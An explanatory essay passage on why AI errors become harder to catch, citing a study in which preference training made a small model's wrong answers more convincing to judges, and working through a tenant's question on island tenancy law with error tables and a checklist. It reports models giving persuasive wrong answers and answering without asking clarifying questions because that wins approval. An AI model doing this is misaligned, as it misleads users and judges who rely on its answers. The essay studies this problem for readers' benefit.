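Training on human preferences appeared to make mistakes harder to catch. The researchers looked at wrong answers by Tülu 3.1 8B, a small open model, that judges had accepted when they saw only the answer. Before preference training, the model's reasoning led judges to reject 72% of these answers, compared with 60% afterwards. More accurate models also tended to score lower on the measure, mainly because of their wrong answers.

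Persuasive writing may not be the only reason. As a model improves, it stops making the easy mistakes, and those that remain are harder to spot no matter how the model explains them. The judges were also small models that agreed only moderately with the students.

A more accurate model can leave users with fewer undetected errors even if each error is harder to catch. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and users catch 70% of its mistakes. They then believe a wrong answer 6% of the time. If a new model is wrong only 5% of the time but users catch just half of its mistakes, that figure falls to 2.5%. The danger comes from training that makes answers more convincing without making them more accurate. If such training left the first model's error rate at 20% but users caught only half of its mistakes, they would believe a wrong answer 10% of the time.

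Zhu and colleagues found that having models rewrite explanations in simpler or more structured forms, or express doubt where confidence was low, didn't reliably help judges. In mathematics, comparing the answer with several other attempts and pointing out where they disagreed did help. For factual questions, the only method that consistently helped was having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones.

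In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports a similar impression from using the newest model. He writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A clerk can catch an invented court case by looking it up, but the same check won't show that a memo citing only real cases has overlooked the client's best argument.

### A tenancy question in a small jurisdiction

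Suppose a tenant rents a flat from month to month in an island jurisdiction of 80,000 people. Landlords there could end such a tenancy with one month's notice until 2024, when the legislature raised the notice period to three months, except for lodgers who share the owner's home. The tenant asks a model, "My landlord gave me a month's notice. Do I have to leave?"

A model is likely to have trouble recalling the island's tenancy law because few people have written about it, while a great deal of text discusses tenancies in larger countries. If the model doesn't know the island's rule, it may give the rule of a neighbour with a similar legal system, in the same confident tone it would use for a correct answer. Newer models are less likely than older ones to invent a statute.

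The existing text is likely to be inconsistent, because most pages about the island will date from before 2024 and give the old rule of one month. Those older pages all give the same figure, so a model trained on them can repeat the same error every time. Asking the model several times is therefore a poor test. If the answers differ, the tenant knows something is wrong, but four identical answers may only mean that the model learned the old rule well. Asking another company's model is little better, because its training text probably has the same gap.

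Training should help the model apply the rule more than recall it. The model has been trained to read conditions and exceptions in many other settings, so it can probably apply the lodger exemption once it has the text. But it may answer without asking whether the tenant shares a home with the owner, since a complete-looking answer often gets more approval than a question.

The only feedback available during the work comes from search. If the model finds the current statute, it doesn't need to remember the notice period, and the Thai law example suggests that search can recover most of the accuracy lost to poor recall. But search can also return an old government leaflet. And as the legal research tools showed, a real source may not support the claim it is cited for.

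No published test is likely to cover the island's tenancy law, so a high score on a large country's bar exam is weak evidence that a model will answer this question correctly. The percentages below are assumptions to show how the errors might shift: the model recalls the current rule from memory 40% of the time, finds it with search 90% of the time, and applies the right rule correctly 85% of the time.

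| How the tenant gets the answer | Right rule, applied correctly | Wrong rule | Right rule, applied wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers from memory | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Model searches first | 76.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Tenant gives the model the current statute | 85% | 0% | 15% |

When the model answers from memory, about nine in ten of its errors come from using the wrong rule, which the tenant could discover by looking up the notice period. The model is much more reliable with search, but more than half of its errors then come from misapplying the right rule, and those are harder for someone without legal training to find.

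The tenant should therefore check the following, starting with what is easiest:

1. Open the official version of the statute, and make sure it includes amendments up to today.
2. Find the sentence that states the notice period, and compare it with the model's answer.
3. Check when the 2024 amendment took effect and whether it applies to tenancies that began earlier.
4. Read the definitions and exemptions, and tell the model about any fact that might matter, such as sharing a kitchen with the owner.
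5. Ask a local tenants' adviser whether the courts have interpreted the rule differently.

If the model wrongly says that one month is enough, the tenant may move out. The landlord has no reason to object, no court hears the case, and the mistake never appears in any error rate.
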